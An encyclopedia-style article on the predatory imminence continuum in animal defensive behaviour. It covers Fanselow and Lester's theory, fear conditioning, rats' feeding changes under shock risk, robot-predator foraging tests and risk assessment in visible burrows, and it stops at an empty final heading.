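# Graded defensive behavior along the predatory imminence continuum

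## The predatory imminence continuum and where it came from

The predatory imminence continuum is a theory of how prey animals choose among their defenses. The American psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed it in 1988, based mainly on experiments with rats, and researchers who study fear in rodents and people still use it. Its central claim is that an animal's defense depends on how close to capture the animal perceives itself to be. As capture seems closer, the animal shifts from taking precautions to hiding, and then to violent escape.

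A rat leaves its nest to look for food in an area where it has met cats before. No cat is in sight, but the rat moves forward with its body stretched out and eats more at each meal so that it can make fewer trips. Fanselow and Lester called such precautions pre-encounter defense. If the rat then detects a cat, it stops foraging, moves to the nearest wall and freezes, staying alert but not moving except to breathe. This is post-encounter defense. If the cat seizes it anyway, the rat screams, jumps and struggles to get free, which is circa-strike defense (*circa* is Latin for "around").

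Throughout this sequence, the rat does more than choose between stopping and carrying on. Engineers who build robots, vehicles and AI systems face a related choice, because a machine that can only halt or proceed as normal has no response suited to a possible danger.

### What makes a predator imminent

Predatory imminence is how close an animal perceives itself to be to capture. Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, gave probability, timing and the identity of the predator as much weight as physical distance. For example, predators hunt near water, and as the chance of meeting one there rises, imminence increases even if the path from the nest to the water stays the same length. Prey animals change how they feed and drink in response.

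Fanselow, in *Negative valence systems* (2022), reviews field observations of Thomson's gazelles, which suggest that the animals respond to the type, speed and direction of a threat as well as its distance. A gazelle lets a hyena come nearer than a lion before it runs. It runs from a cheetah at a greater distance than from a lion, although the lion is bigger, because the cheetah is faster. It also lets a car come nearer when the car is going to pass to one side than when it is heading straight at the gazelle. Woodruff (2025), in *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, adds the closeness of a refuge, since a predator ten meters away matters less to an animal at the mouth of its burrow.

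If imminence is defined as a perception, nobody can measure it directly, which allows a circular argument: a rat froze because imminence was moderate, and imminence must have been moderate because the rat froze. Experimenters can avoid this only by first fixing the circumstances (the distance, the odds of a shock, the presence or absence of a predator) and then predicting the behavior from them. The modes of defense therefore need triggers that an observer can identify without looking at the animal's behavior.

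### The safe state and the three modes

*Timing and the transition between modes in the defensive behavior system* (Fanselow, Hoffman and Zhuravka, 2019) lists such triggers, along with the behavior and function of each mode. It also matches each mode to what the predator is doing at that moment, drawing on the psychologist William Timberlake's account of how animals feed. A predator has to search for prey, then catch it, then eat it. Prey need a different defense for each stage, because a defense that works against a searching cat does nothing against a cat that is already biting the rat.

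| State or mode | Stage of the predator's hunt | Trigger | Typical behavior in rats | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state ("preferred activity") | None under way | No threat, or as little threat as the species ever enjoys | Ordinary feeding, nest care and reproduction | Balance the animal's needs |
| Pre-encounter defense | Foraging | Past experience of predators or threats | Stretched approach, fewer and larger meals, retreat to the nest | Make a meeting with a predator less likely |
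| Post-encounter defense | Search and approach | Detection of a predator, or of a signal for one | Freezing, close to a wall or object | Make detection and attack less likely |
| Circa-strike defense | Capture and eating | A predator that is touching the prey or about to | Screaming, jumping, darting, vigorous escape | Survive contact |

Fanselow and colleagues point out that every defense in the table must sometimes fail, or the predators that live on that prey would die out. *Anxiety, fear, panic* (Hoffman, Trott and colleagues, 2022) pairs the modes, in order, with the three emotional states in its title.

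Researchers disagree about where one defensive mode ends and the next begins. Fanselow and colleagues limit circa-strike defense to the time immediately before or during physical contact. Mobbs and Kim (2015), in *Neuroethological studies of fear, anxiety, and risky decision-making in rodents and humans*, start it earlier, when the predator begins to chase prey that has noticed it. Woodruff counts fleeing, along with freezing, as a common post-encounter defense. If a rat runs from a charging cat that is still several meters away, Mobbs and Kim would call its flight circa-strike, Woodruff would call it post-encounter, and the table has no obvious row for it. The disagreement is partly about words, but researchers have to settle it before they can test whether flight belongs to one mode.

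### From flight distance to a selection rule

The oldest piece of the theory comes from the Swiss zoologist Heini Hediger, who observed in the 1930s that a wild animal lets an enemy approach to a certain distance and then runs. He named this the flight distance, and field biologists now call it flight-initiation distance. *Motor Patterns of Defense*, a survey of rodent behavior, draws on Hediger's 1934 work to claim that wild rats and mice usually freeze at the first sign of a predator and change to flight, threat or a lunging bite only when the predator comes within a critical distance. Flight distance can be measured in the field and predicts when an animal will flee, but as Fanselow objects, it does not explain why the animal flees at that point instead of doing something else.

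Robert Bolles, an American psychologist, approached the problem through laboratory research. Earlier psychologists had mostly treated fear as a general drive that stirred an animal into action, and thought that whatever the animal was doing when the fear subsided would become a habit. In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), Bolles argued that fear instead narrows an animal's behavior to a small set of inborn defenses typical of its species. Evolution would favor such defenses because an animal that had to learn by trial and error which movements save it from a cat would seldom live to use the lesson.

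Two kinds of deermouse illustrate the idea. Mobbs and Kim report that a woodland subspecies tends to freeze, which works against weasels, while a subspecies from dry country leaps straight up, which works against gopher snakes. Neither animal has to invent its response, but inborn defenses are inflexible, and one that worked on average for an animal's ancestors may be wrong today. Most mammals also have several inborn defenses, and Bolles's theory did not specify which one a frightened animal would use.

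Stanley Ratner of Michigan State University had already given part of an answer in a 1967 chapter, which *Startle-Freeze Behaviour in Weaned Pigs* (Blackshaw, Blackshaw and McGlone, 1998) summarizes. He arranged defenses by defensive distance, the distance between an animal and the threat. The animal freezes when the threat is far off and tries to escape as the threat comes nearer. If the predator catches it, the animal goes into tonic immobility, a long, limp stillness that physical restraint brings on. *Heart Rate in Bobwhite During Defensive (Tonic) Immobility and Freezing* (Eyer, 1974), a dissertation that Ratner supervised, gives a later version of the series with fighting between escape and immobility.

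Freezing and tonic immobility look alike, so Ratner may have counted one response twice. Eyer tested this with sixteen quail. He recorded each bird's heart rate during freezing, with his gloved hands about ten centimeters away, and during tonic immobility, after he had turned the bird on its back and held it down for 30 seconds. The heart beat faster in the first part of tonic immobility than during freezing, which is consistent with two separate responses, although heart rate alone cannot prove it. There is better evidence that tonic immobility, the last step in the series, is useful. Woodruff describes a study of captive ducks in which foxes seized 50 birds. The birds went still in the foxes' jaws, and 29 survived, often because a fox put down its motionless catch to chase something that moved.

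Fanselow and Lester kept Bolles's inborn defenses and Ratner's idea of ordering them, but replaced physical distance with perceived imminence, so that time, probability and the nature of the predator could count as well. They also extended the series back to safety, to include the precautions an animal takes before any threat appears, whereas Ratner's begins when the animal notices something threatening. These changes let them answer a question Bolles had left open, which was how to predict which of its defenses an animal will use at a given moment. Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum* calls the answer a response-selection rule, in which the prey's perception of how likely it is to be eaten determines the form of its defense.

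### Fear conditioning

Most of the evidence for this rule comes from rats and mice that have never met a predator. Experimenters frighten them by fear conditioning, in which an animal learns that a harmless signal comes before something painful. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, put a mouse in an unfamiliar chamber, waited three minutes, gave it one two-second shock through the floor and took it out 30 seconds later. The next day they returned the mouse to the same chamber for eight minutes, without a shock, and used software that compared video frames to measure how much of the time it froze. The shock is the unconditional stimulus, because it provokes a reaction without any training. The chamber, or a tone played before the shock, is the conditional stimulus, and the freezing that it comes to provoke is a conditional response. A rat does not freeze if it is shocked the moment it enters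 the chamber, because it has had no time to connect the place with the pain. Fanselow therefore concludes that the rat freezes in response to the place and not to the shock, which makes it jump and squeal. Researchers call reactions that do not depend on a pairing nonassociative. An already frightened rat, for instance, startles harder at a loud noise that nobody has ever paired with a shock.

Fanselow argues that animals learn to recognize most of their predators, so a fear learned from shock can serve as a model of the fear of a predator. Many researchers think instead that animals recognize their natural predators from birth, which would make a learned fear of a tone a poor model. Fanselow grants that rats freeze the first time they meet a cat, but they don't if they and the cat enter the chamber at the same instant, and shock produces the same pattern. He also notes that rhesus macaques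 born in the wild feared snakes, while those born in the laboratory did not until they had watched another macaque react with fear to a snake. When the psychologist Susan Mineka showed monkeys a film edited so that the other monkey seemed to fear a flower, they learned very little. On this view, animals evolved their defenses and a readiness to learn certain dangers quickly, but they learn what most of those dangers are from experience.

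This is a good argument that fear conditioning occurs in nature, but a weaker one that experiments in a small chamber capture the whole continuum. A shock has no position and does not come closer, and the animal cannot run from it to a burrow. Conditioning experiments are best suited to studying the passage from detection to contact, and other methods are needed for the rest.

### What "graded" means

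People often describe defense along the continuum as graded, but the word is ambiguous. It can mean that perceived danger rises smoothly, or that the animal has a few distinct responses and switches between them at certain points on that scale. Fanselow's theory involves both, and he explains how they fit together by comparing the animal to a car. Imminence is the car's speed, the current defense is the gear, and the vigor of the defense is the engine speed. As imminence rises, the animal performs the same defense more vigorously until it reaches a point where it switches to a different one.

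No single quantity a researcher might use to measure fear, such as how much a rat moves, rises steadily with danger. A rat almost stops moving when it detects a cat, then moves vigorously when the cat grabs it. A small rise in imminence can therefore change behavior greatly near the point where an animal switches defenses, while a larger rise elsewhere only slightly intensifies the current defense. According to Fanselow's laboratory, the brain structures behind freezing and those behind violent escape inhibit each other, which would let an animal switch quickly without getting stuck in a mixture of the two.

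Fanselow holds that each defensive mode includes preparations for the next, so the changeover is not wholly abrupt. A frozen rat, for example, is already primed to burst into motion. Experiments still need to establish how sharp the switches are, because the curves he draws to illustrate his car analogy are, by his own description, hypothetical.

### The same modes in a worm

The theory isn't restricted to rodents, but researchers have seldom applied it to invertebrates. Quach, Hughes and Chalasani (2025), in *Interdependence between SEB-3 receptor and NLP-49 peptides...*, applied it to two species of nematode. The prey was *C. elegans*, a millimeter-long worm that eats bacteria. The predator was *Pristionchus pacificus*, which also eats bacteria but bites other worms and guards its food against them. An adult *C. elegans* can survive hours of biting, so it has time to learn from the attacks.

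Quach and colleagues put one *C. elegans* and four predators in an arena 9.5 millimeters across, with a two-millimeter patch of bacteria in the middle. The patch held both the prey's food and nearly all the danger. Within the first hour, worms that shared the arena with predators left the patch more often, and stayed away longer, than worms without predators. The researchers classed this as circa-strike defense, in which the worm escapes a bite, leaves and eventually comes back. Over six hours, more and more of the exposed worms fed with only the mouth at the edge of the patch and the rest of the body stretched outside it, ready to withdraw, which the researchers classed as post-encounter defense.

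To look for pre-encounter defense, the researchers moved worms to a fresh patch with no predators. Some had spent two or four hours in an arena where a predator could block the only gap out of the patch. Worms exposed for four hours were slower to enter the new patch, and even those exposed for two hours explored less of it. Injury does not seem to explain the caution, since bitten worms crawled as fast as the others and went back to normal exploration after six hours in a safe patch.

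The worms' escape from a bite appeared first and needed no training. They learned the two modes that come earlier on the continuum through experience. In much the same way, rats jump at a shock without training but learn to freeze at the signal. The specific behaviors differ between the two animals. A worm that has detected danger in its food keeps eating from a safer position, and its stretched posture looks more like what a rat does before it has found any threat.

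Quach and colleagues also chose which behaviors to assign to each mode, so their finding of three modes is weak evidence that three exist in nature. Their comparison of predators is more persuasive. Defenses grew stronger as the predators became more lethal, and only predators that could kill brought out all three modes, as one would expect from a theory based on the perceived closeness of death.

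## How rats change their feeding before any threat appears

An animal that stayed in its nest whenever danger was possible would starve. In pre-encounter defense, the mildest form, the animal therefore keeps looking for food but changes when, where and how it gets it. An ordinary fear-conditioning session can't show these changes because it lasts only minutes and the experimenter feeds the animal afterward regardless of what it does. To see them, researchers had to let rats live beside a danger for weeks.

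### Living beside an electrified floor

In *Changes in feeding and foraging patterns as an antipredator defensive strategy*, Fanselow, Lester and Helmstetter (1988) used a closed economy, where an animal has to earn all its food inside the apparatus. Each rat lived in a chamber with two compartments. One was a nest with sawdust bedding and a water bottle, and the other had a lever that delivered food and a metal grid floor that could deliver shocks. The shocks came at random times, at most 1.25 an hour, without warning and regardless of what the rat was doing. Shocks could not reach the nest, so a rat on the grid could escape by running there.

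The rat had to press a lever to start each meal, 10 times in one condition and 90 times in another. After that, every press brought a pellet until the rat stopped pressing for a while, which ended the meal. To start another meal, it had to complete the 10 or 90 presses again. The rat could therefore choose both how often it ate and how much it ate each time.

Once the shocks began, the rats ate fewer but larger meals. They seemed to eat a little less in total and use the food more efficiently, and they maintained their weight. They also received fewer shocks than they would have with their old meal pattern.

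The rats changed their meals more when a meal required 90 presses than when it required 10, probably because they made those presses on the grid. Each meal a rat cuts spares it the time in danger that those presses would take. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rat needs 300 pellets a day, presses once a second to begin a meal, and spends three seconds on each pellet, with all the pressing and eating done on the grid.

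| Price of a meal | Time at risk with 10 meals of 30 pellets | Time at risk with 5 meals of 60 pellets | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 presses | 30 min | 22 min 30 s | 25% |
| 10 presses | 16 min 40 s | 15 min 50 s | 5% |

In every cell of the table, the rat eats the same amount of food in 15 minutes, and only the time it spends working for meals changes. Because the shocks come at random, the expected number of shocks is proportional to the time on the grid. Halving the number of meals therefore cuts that number by a quarter when meals take more work to obtain and by a twentieth when they take less.

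Rats respond in much the same way when food takes more work to get, even without danger. Schuessler, Zambetti and colleagues (2020), in *The Risky Closed Economy*, trace the method to 1972 experiments in which rats took fewer, larger meals when each meal required more presses. The risk of shock acts like extra work required to enter the feeding area.

Fanselow and his colleagues also shocked rats in a chamber separate from where they lived and ate, and those rats did not change their meals. Rats changed how they fed only when the danger was in the place where they had to feed. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that pain or general stress alters a rat's appetite.

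### More shocks, and different rats

Two of the same researchers later tested whether the change in feeding depends on the amount of danger. They required 50 presses for each meal and gave separate groups of rats 12, 24, 48 or 96 random shocks a day. At 12 shocks a day, the rats ate larger meals but about as many as before. At 24, they ate fewer but larger meals, and their total intake held steady. At 48 and 96, they ate less overall, and at 96 both the number and size of their meals fell sharply.

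This is good evidence of gradation within a single mode of defense. As the risk rose, the rats first rearranged their feeding without eating less, and then began to eat less. Every group also received fewer than half the shocks it would have received if it had kept moving around the chamber as before. Eating fewer, larger meals cannot explain all of this reduction, since the 12-shock group ate as often as before. The rats must also have spent less time on the grid for other reasons.

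Male and female rats trade food for safety differently. Researchers at the University of Washington kept 8 male rats, 12 females, and 8 females without ovaries in closed economies for about two months, including two weeks with roughly two shocks an hour. Both sexes reduced their time on the grid by similar proportions and ate fewer meals. The males compensated with larger meals and grew at close to their normal rate, while the females ate smaller meals and lost weight. Removing the ovaries made little difference to the females' strategy, so the researchers suspect that it forms during early development. The males also returned to the feeding area sooner after the shocks stopped.

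According to Schuessler and colleagues, the rats in the 1988 experiment, which enlarged their meals and kept gaining weight, were female, so this response is not limited to males. Those rats faced at most 1.25 shocks an hour, and females may begin to sacrifice food at a lower level of danger than males. An experiment with both sexes at several shock rates could test this explanation.

Schuessler and colleagues also tried the method on seven male mice, with about two shocks an hour. The mice did not eat larger meals, and they lost weight during the shock period, much like the female rats. They still avoided the feeding area two weeks after the last shock. Schuessler and colleagues think the schedule was too harsh for mice, which suggests that an animal's size or species can shift the point at which precautions start to reduce how much it eats.

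### Changing the time of day

Rats can also reduce their exposure by eating at a different time of day. In *Time-Specific Fear Acts as a Non-Photic Entraining Stimulus of Circadian Rhythms*, researchers shocked rats only in the dark, when rats normally feed. By the last two days of unsignaled shock, the rats took about 335 pellets in the light and 203 in the dark, although they still moved around more in the dark.

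Schuessler and colleagues report that when a signal comes before each shock, the changes in feeding and activity almost disappear, because the rats can eat as usual and leave the grid when the signal starts. This fits the theory well, since precautions are useful against a danger that an animal cannot detect in time, and a reliable signal lets it wait until it detects the danger.

The order of the shock conditions also matters. Some of the rats in the day-and-night experiment lived with unsignaled shocks first and signaled ones afterward, and they kept feeding by day even though they now had a warning. A rat that stays off the grid at night is rewarded by getting no shocks and has little chance to learn that the night has become safer, so the precaution can outlast the conditions that made it worthwhile.

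### Foraging in front of a robot

Schuessler and colleagues caution that footshock represents the general risk of predation, not an encounter with a predator. Closed-economy experiments can therefore show how rats ration their time in a dangerous place, but they reveal little about how a rat adjusts to a predator's position. They also do not show whether wild rats ration their meals in the same way when the danger is a cat.

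In *Amygdala regulates risk of predation in rats*, Choi and Kim (2010) put the danger in a particular place. According to *Neuroscience of instinct* (2010), a University of Washington press account of the work, they trained hungry male rats to leave a nest and fetch food pellets from various distances. They then placed a Lego robot, about twice the size of a rat, at the far end. When a rat came near the food, the robot lunged about 23 centimeters, snapped its jaws and returned to its place.

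The rats ran to the nest and froze briefly. Then they paced inside it, came out slowly and tried again. Most learned to fetch the pellet 25 centimeters from the nest, where the robot could not reach them, but none got the pellet at 76 centimeters. A rule that only let the rats stop or proceed would not produce this pattern, because the same rat at the same moment would go for one pellet but not the other.

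Jeansok Kim, one of the two researchers, compares the rat's decision to the school problem about when two trains will meet, and says the rat weighs its own speed, the predator's speed and the distance each has to cover. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the pellets farther from the nest were also closer to the robot, and the robot made the same programmed lunge each time. A rat that avoided one end of the arena would have behaved the same way.

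In a later version of the task, reported in *'Fearful-place' coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, four rats fetched every pellet before the robot appeared but only 3.6 percent while it was active. Their trip out also slowed from 2.7 seconds to about 5.5. It fell to 3.0 seconds once the robot was gone, in the same series of sessions. The rats and mice that had lived with shocks recovered much more slowly, perhaps because the robot frightened rats without hurting them.

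In the robot experiments, the robot is in plain view and a rat that has just run from it has detected a threat, so these are not a pure test of pre-encounter defense. As in the closed economy, however, the rat continues to forage under a changed plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, offered rats two feeding locations, one with a reward they preferred. With the robot present, the rats shifted toward the safer location.

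The sex difference is harder to study with this task. According to *Estimating foraging behavior in rodents using a modified paradigm*, females took longer than males to finish foraging whether or not the robot was present, so their slowness may not reflect greater fear.

### What the amygdala contributes

Choi and Kim also found that rats' caution rose and fell with activity in the amygdala, a deep brain structure long linked to fear. Rats with a damaged amygdala ran straight for food near the robot and barely flinched when it lunged. Inactivating the amygdala with the drug muscimol had the same effect. Bicuculline, which increases neural activity, left rats too afraid to fetch even a pellet at a safe distance.

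Damage to the amygdala does not remove every kind of caution, however. In *A Functional Role of the Amygdala in Rats*, a 2014 dissertation from the same university, Earnest Kim put rats with amygdala damage in a closed economy with random shocks. They did not change their feeding pattern as intact rats did, but they still avoided the feeding area. In a variation that Schuessler and colleagues describe, the chamber had one lever near the nest and another at the far end. Intact rats that had preferred the far lever switched to the near one when the shocks began, but rats with amygdala damage did not. Avoiding a dangerous place and reorganizing meals around it seem to depend on partly different brain circuits.

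Researchers disagree about what the amygdala does during foraging. Choi and Kim's result suggests that its neurons signal a threat and so trigger defense. According to *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision*, later recordings from single neurons in the basolateral amygdala, part of the amygdala, do not fit that explanation. The 2026 recordings by Kim and colleagues give the explanation more support, since basolateral neurons responded mainly to the robot. Neurons in the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked both the threat and the value of the reward.

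### Does fear conditioning occur in foraging rats?

If rats take precautions because of past experience, it matters how they learn from an attack. Fanselow holds that they learn by association, and in 2022 researchers at the University of Washington tested whether rats learn this way while foraging.

Researchers implanted wires under the skin of each rat's neck and back, since a predator would strike there rather than at the paws. Each rat left its nest to fetch a pellet 125 centimeters away, and three of the four groups heard a tone as they did so. When the rats came within 25 centimeters of the food, the first group received a shock, the second saw a model owl swoop toward them, and the third saw the owl and felt the shock a tenth of a second later. The fourth group had the owl and the shock without the tone. Every rat fled to the nest. The next day the researchers let the rats forage again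 and played the tone for a minute as they neared the pellet.

Rats that had experienced the tone with only the shock, or with only the owl, largely ignored the tone and took the food. Most rats that had experienced the owl and the shock together ran for the nest, even in the group that had never heard the tone before. The researchers attributed this to a nonassociative process, in which a realistic attack had made the rats readier to flee from anything sudden. In a small chamber, a single pairing of the tone and the shock made rats freeze for about half of the tone the next day, so the two were strong enough to produce learning.

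In the experiment's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer questioned this conclusion, asking whether the rats had learned to fear the tone but were too hungry to show it. The researchers responded by training eight more rats and playing the tone while the nest gate was shut. These rats did not reliably freeze, even after three pairings of tone and shock, which makes this explanation less likely. The researchers still allow that the rats' hearts or breathing might have shown fear that their movements did not.

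Chris Cain, another reviewer, pointed out that the rats exposed to the owl and the shock were also slow to leave the nest the next day, so they had evidently learned to fear the arena. That fear could have made them flee from an unfamiliar tone, just as a frightened rat startles more at a noise. If so, associative learning still shaped their defense, with the arena as the signal. The closed-economy results are consistent with this, since rats in those experiments changed their feeding only when the shocks came where they fed. Cain noted that the evidence for a nonassociative process would be clearer if the rats had also fled from the tone in a different place, which the researchers had not tested.

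## How animals investigate a possible danger

A rat can spend less time exposed by eating larger meals or feeding by day, but to learn whether a predator is nearby, it has to look, listen and sniff, often by moving toward the place where the predator might be. The psychologists Robert and Caroline Blanchard called this cautious information-gathering risk assessment. Spangler, Gautam and colleagues report in *Nocturnal Risk Assessment and Its Association With Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) that the Blanchards' definition covers analysis of both the threat and the situation in which the animal meets it. A mouse that checks whether its tunnel is clear is therefore assessing risk, just like one that sniffs at a cat.

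Closer investigation gives an animal better information but puts it in more danger. Rodents have several ways of investigating, which differ in how much information they provide and how much they expose the animal.

### The acts of risk assessment

In the stretched-attend posture, a rodent extends its head and body toward something while its hind feet stay put. According to *Investigate*, an entry in a mouse behavior catalog from Stanford's Department of Comparative Medicine, the mouse braces its hind legs and pushes forward with its belly pressed to the ground. It then raises its head to point its eyes, ears and whiskers at the possible danger. Most of its body stays in a safe place, and it can pull back quickly.

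*Display of individuality in avoidance behavior and risk assessment of inbred mice* shows roughly how far a mouse stretches when it investigates a possible danger. Researchers shocked some mice and, about a day later, reopened a door between each animal's home compartment and a second one. Mice that had not been shocked went straight through, and their bodies measured about 7 centimeters wherever they were. The shocked mice crouched and froze at the back of the home compartment. Occasionally they approached the door, stretching to as much as 10 centimeters to bring their noses closer to the opening while keeping their hindquarters back. Before the door opened, the shocked mice had moved around as much as the others, so they were responding to the opening and were not fearful all the time.

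The stretched posture also fades as a place becomes familiar. *An 8-cage imaging system for automated analyses of mouse behavior* counted a mouse as stretched when it moved slower than one centimeter per second and its outline was more than 2.3 times as long as it was wide. Eight mice met this definition 19 percent of the time in their first hour in a new cage and 6 percent in the second. A display of moving lines brought the posture back for about ten minutes, while a picture of a yellow moth had no effect. The definition uses only speed and shape, so some of the recorded stretches may have had nothing to do with danger.

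The flat-back approach is a moving version of the stretched-attend posture. In *Deficiency of CAMSAP2 impairs olfaction and the morphogenesis of mitral cells*, mice could approach a deeply anesthetized rat. They came forward slowly with their heads low, flattened their backs as they drew near, and finished with their bodies extended and their heads thrust forward. They usually retreated afterward. The approach is riskier than a stretched-attend posture because the mouse leaves cover, but it brings the mouse close enough to smell the rat in detail. Keeping low and moving slowly presumably make the mouse harder to notice.

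An animal investigating a possible danger may stretch in place or move forward while stretched, and one behavior can decrease while the other increases. In *Temporary Depletion of Microglia during the Early Postnatal Period*, juvenile rats could hide behind a barrier or investigate a cloth. Normal rats spent more time stretching in place, in the stretched-attend posture, when the cloth smelled of cat. Rats that had lost many of their microglia, the brain's immune cells, soon after birth spent less time in that posture than normal rats did, but they spent more time moving forward while stretched and approached the cloth more. They were still investigating, but in a way that exposed them more.

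A burrowing animal can also scan from the mouth of its tunnel. From there it can see the whole open area and smell scents drifting across it while most of its body stays underground. It may still miss a predator that is hiding or keeping still.

Sniffing while crouched requires even less movement. The animal stays in place and samples the air, which can reveal that a predator is or has been nearby but gives only a rough idea of where. Apart from the sniffing, it looks much like a frozen animal.

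According to McNaughton and Corr (2018), in *Survival circuits and risk assessment*, rats sniff from a crouch or take the stretched-attend posture when a threat is near, and rear on their hind legs when it is less immediate. Rearing gives a wider view but makes the rat easier to see. *Defensive Aggregation (Huddling) in Rattus Norvegicus toward Predator Odor* points to a similar pattern in experiments with cat odor, which increased rearing in some and reduced it in others. In most of the experiments that found more rearing, the rats had a box to hide in, while in those that found less, they had no hiding place or only a wall. A rat with good cover may feel safe enough to stand up and look around.

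### A cat above the burrow

To see these acts in order, the Blanchards had to give rats somewhere to hide and enough time to come out again. They built the visible burrow system, a set of chambers joined by tunnels, some of which open onto a surface area without a ceiling. Cameras film the rats above and below ground, day and night. Laboratory rats settle in readily, sleeping in the burrows by day, going up to the surface at night and forming a social hierarchy.

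In an experiment published in 1989, the Blanchards put a cat in the open area while groups of male and female rats were living in this system. Pearson, Crawley and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity as an approach to ethoexperimental analysis*, a tribute to Robert Blanchard by former students and colleagues, describe what the rats did:

1. They fled into the tunnels and side chambers.
2. They froze there and stayed away from the surface.
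3. They turned toward where the cat had been, crept toward the surface, and looked and sniffed from the tunnel openings.
4. When they found no further sign of the cat, they went back to grooming, playing, eating and mating.

The whole sequence took hours. *The characterization and modelling of antipredator defensive behavior* (Blanchard, Blanchard and colleagues, 1990) reports that rats in the burrows also gave ultrasonic cries, at first about half of the time, and that the cries died away over one to two hours.

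Accounts of the predatory imminence continuum usually describe an animal moving from safety through precaution and freezing to a struggle as danger increases. The rats in the burrow moved in the opposite direction, freezing first, then investigating, and resuming normal activity only as evidence accumulated that the cat had gone.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that takes so long. Suppose a rat in its chamber puts the chance that the cat is still above at 80 percent, and that a look from the tunnel mouth would reveal a cat half the time if one were there. After *n* looks that find nothing, the chance that the cat is there is

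0.8 × 0.5ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

If a rat estimates an 80 percent chance that a cat is present, and each look from its tunnel would reveal the cat half the time, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after each look. One look that reveals no cat lowers it to 67 percent, two to 50, four to 20 and six to about 6. A closer approach that would reveal a cat nine times in ten lowers it from 80 to 29 percent, about as much as three or four looks from the tunnel, but the rat has to leave cover to make it. A rat that stays frozen in its chamber gets no looks, so its estimate can fall only because time has passed. The calculation treats each look as independent, which would be wrong if the cat were hiding somewhere the rat could not see from the tunnel.

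When the rats came back to the surface to eat, they ate in shorter bouts and stopped often to scan their surroundings. In a closed economy, rats living with random shocks did the opposite and ate larger meals. This difference makes sense if scanning helps only against dangers that an animal can see coming, such as a cat but not a shock. However, the two kinds of experiment differ in too many other ways to prove this.

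After the cat appeared, dominant male rats were quicker than subordinate ones to move, groom and cross open areas again. The zoologist David Eilam found something similar in social voles, wild rodents that barn owls hunt. He let an owl attack groups of voles through a wire mesh that kept it from touching them. Before and after the attack, he tested the voles' anxiety in an elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two open arms and two walled ones. The heavier voles hardly changed their behavior, while the lighter ones changed a great deal. Eilam used weight as a stand-in for social rank, so his findings support the result in rats only if heavier voles really did rank higher.

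### A live cat and the smell of one

Cat odor in the visible burrow produces the same sequence in a milder form. Pearson and colleagues report that rats still flee to the side chambers and freeze, but much more briefly than they do with a live cat. They start investigating sooner, approach in a stretched posture and often touch the source of the smell. They also return to normal much faster. Drugs that reduce anxiety increase risk assessment in rats that are freezing because of a live cat, but decrease it in rats exposed to cat odor. This is the expected pattern if risk assessment lies between freezing and normal behavior.

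A cat's odor is an ambiguous sign because it shows that a cat has been in a place but not that it is still there. A rat can also investigate an odor fully, since it can approach and handle a scented object without being bitten. Both could explain why rats get through the sequence faster with an odor than with a live cat. But a live cat also provides sights, sounds and movement, so the two situations differ in the strength of the danger signal as well as its ambiguity.

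Predator odors vary in their effects. *Avoidance behaviour in laboratory house mice (Mus musculus) and Norway rats* compared cat urine, cat body odor and TMT, a chemical found in fox feces. Only TMT made rats freeze, and it also made them sniff more. Cat body odor made them visit the scented box less often. "Predator odor" is therefore too broad a category to assign to one step on the continuum.

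### Mice go back to look sooner

The Blanchards, Parmigiani and their colleagues later showed a live cat to mice in a visible burrow (*Antipredator behavior of Swiss-Webster mice in a visible burrow system*, 1995). Like rats, the mice retreated and ate and drank less, but they did not wait as long to investigate. Within the first five minutes, they alternated quickly between the burrow chambers and the stretch of tunnel near the surface, where they looked around and sniffed, often in the stretched-attend posture. Rats in the same apparatus did not examine the cat in this way.

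Although the mice began investigating early, they stayed in the burrows for 14 hours or more, so early investigation evidently does not mean a quick return to normal behavior. The researchers suggest that the difference between the species may be connected to the rats' ultrasonic alarm cries, which mice do not make, but they do not explain how. Perhaps rats can learn from each other's cries that a cat is nearby, while mice have to look for themselves.

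How mice investigated a plush toy cat depended on whether they had already met a live cat. Mice that had never met one returned to the surface almost at once and touched the toy many times. Mice that had met one were slower to come out and touched the toy less, though they were less cautious than they had been with the live cat. They seem to have needed more evidence before they treated the toy as safe.

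### The rat exposure test

A colony in a burrow shows the full course of risk assessment, but studying one takes a lot of space and hours of video. *The rat exposure test* (2004) describes a smaller apparatus for measuring risk assessment in single mice. A tunnel connects the mouse's home chamber to an open area, and a wire mesh screen separates that area from a rat. The floor is covered with familiar bedding, which the mouse can push around to bury things. After the mouse gets used to the apparatus, the researchers put a rat dosed with amphetamine, a stimulant, behind the screen. Other mice get a toy rat instead.

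The test puts refuge and predator close together. *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Anxiety* describes a version for Indian field mice with a home chamber 7 centimeters square, a tunnel 13 centimeters long and an open area of 23 by 12 centimeters, so a mouse can reach either the screen or its home with a short run.

Mice of the BALB/c strain took the stretched-attend posture and approached while stretched more often in front of a live rat than a toy one. They also froze more, spent more time in the home chamber and touched the screen less. These totals cannot show whether the mice froze before they investigated, as rats do in the burrow, or alternated between the two.

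The researchers then compared four strains, two outbred and two inbred, meaning that the animals in each inbred strain are almost genetically identical. The inbred strains tended to behave more extremely. Of the two inbred strains, C57BL/6 mice hid, froze, stretched and buried more than BALB/c mice, which buried very little. This did not fit the behavior the strains were known for in tests that use unfamiliar places and unpleasant stimuli.

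Rats show a similar mismatch. Brüske, Vendruscolo and Ramos (2007), in *Two inbred rat strains contrasting for anxiety-related behaviors*, compared two strains that differ in standard anxiety tests such as the elevated plus maze. Both became more fearful when they smelled a cat, with no clear difference between the strains. An animal that is timid about open spaces is therefore not necessarily more cautious about predators, so researchers who want to predict how an animal will investigate a predator need to test it with one, or at least with its smell. Yet all four mouse strains used the stretched-attend posture a great deal, which suggests that it is a basic part of a mouse's defense.

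A companion's presence also affects how mice respond to a threat. In *Rank- and threat-dependent social modulation of innate defensive behaviors*, mice spent five minutes next to a live rat behind a perforated transparent wall, both alone and in pairs. Having a partner made the mice less stressed, and dominant and subordinate mice adjusted their defenses in different ways. Tests of single mice may therefore exaggerate how defensive mice are in a group.

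### Ambiguity or distance?

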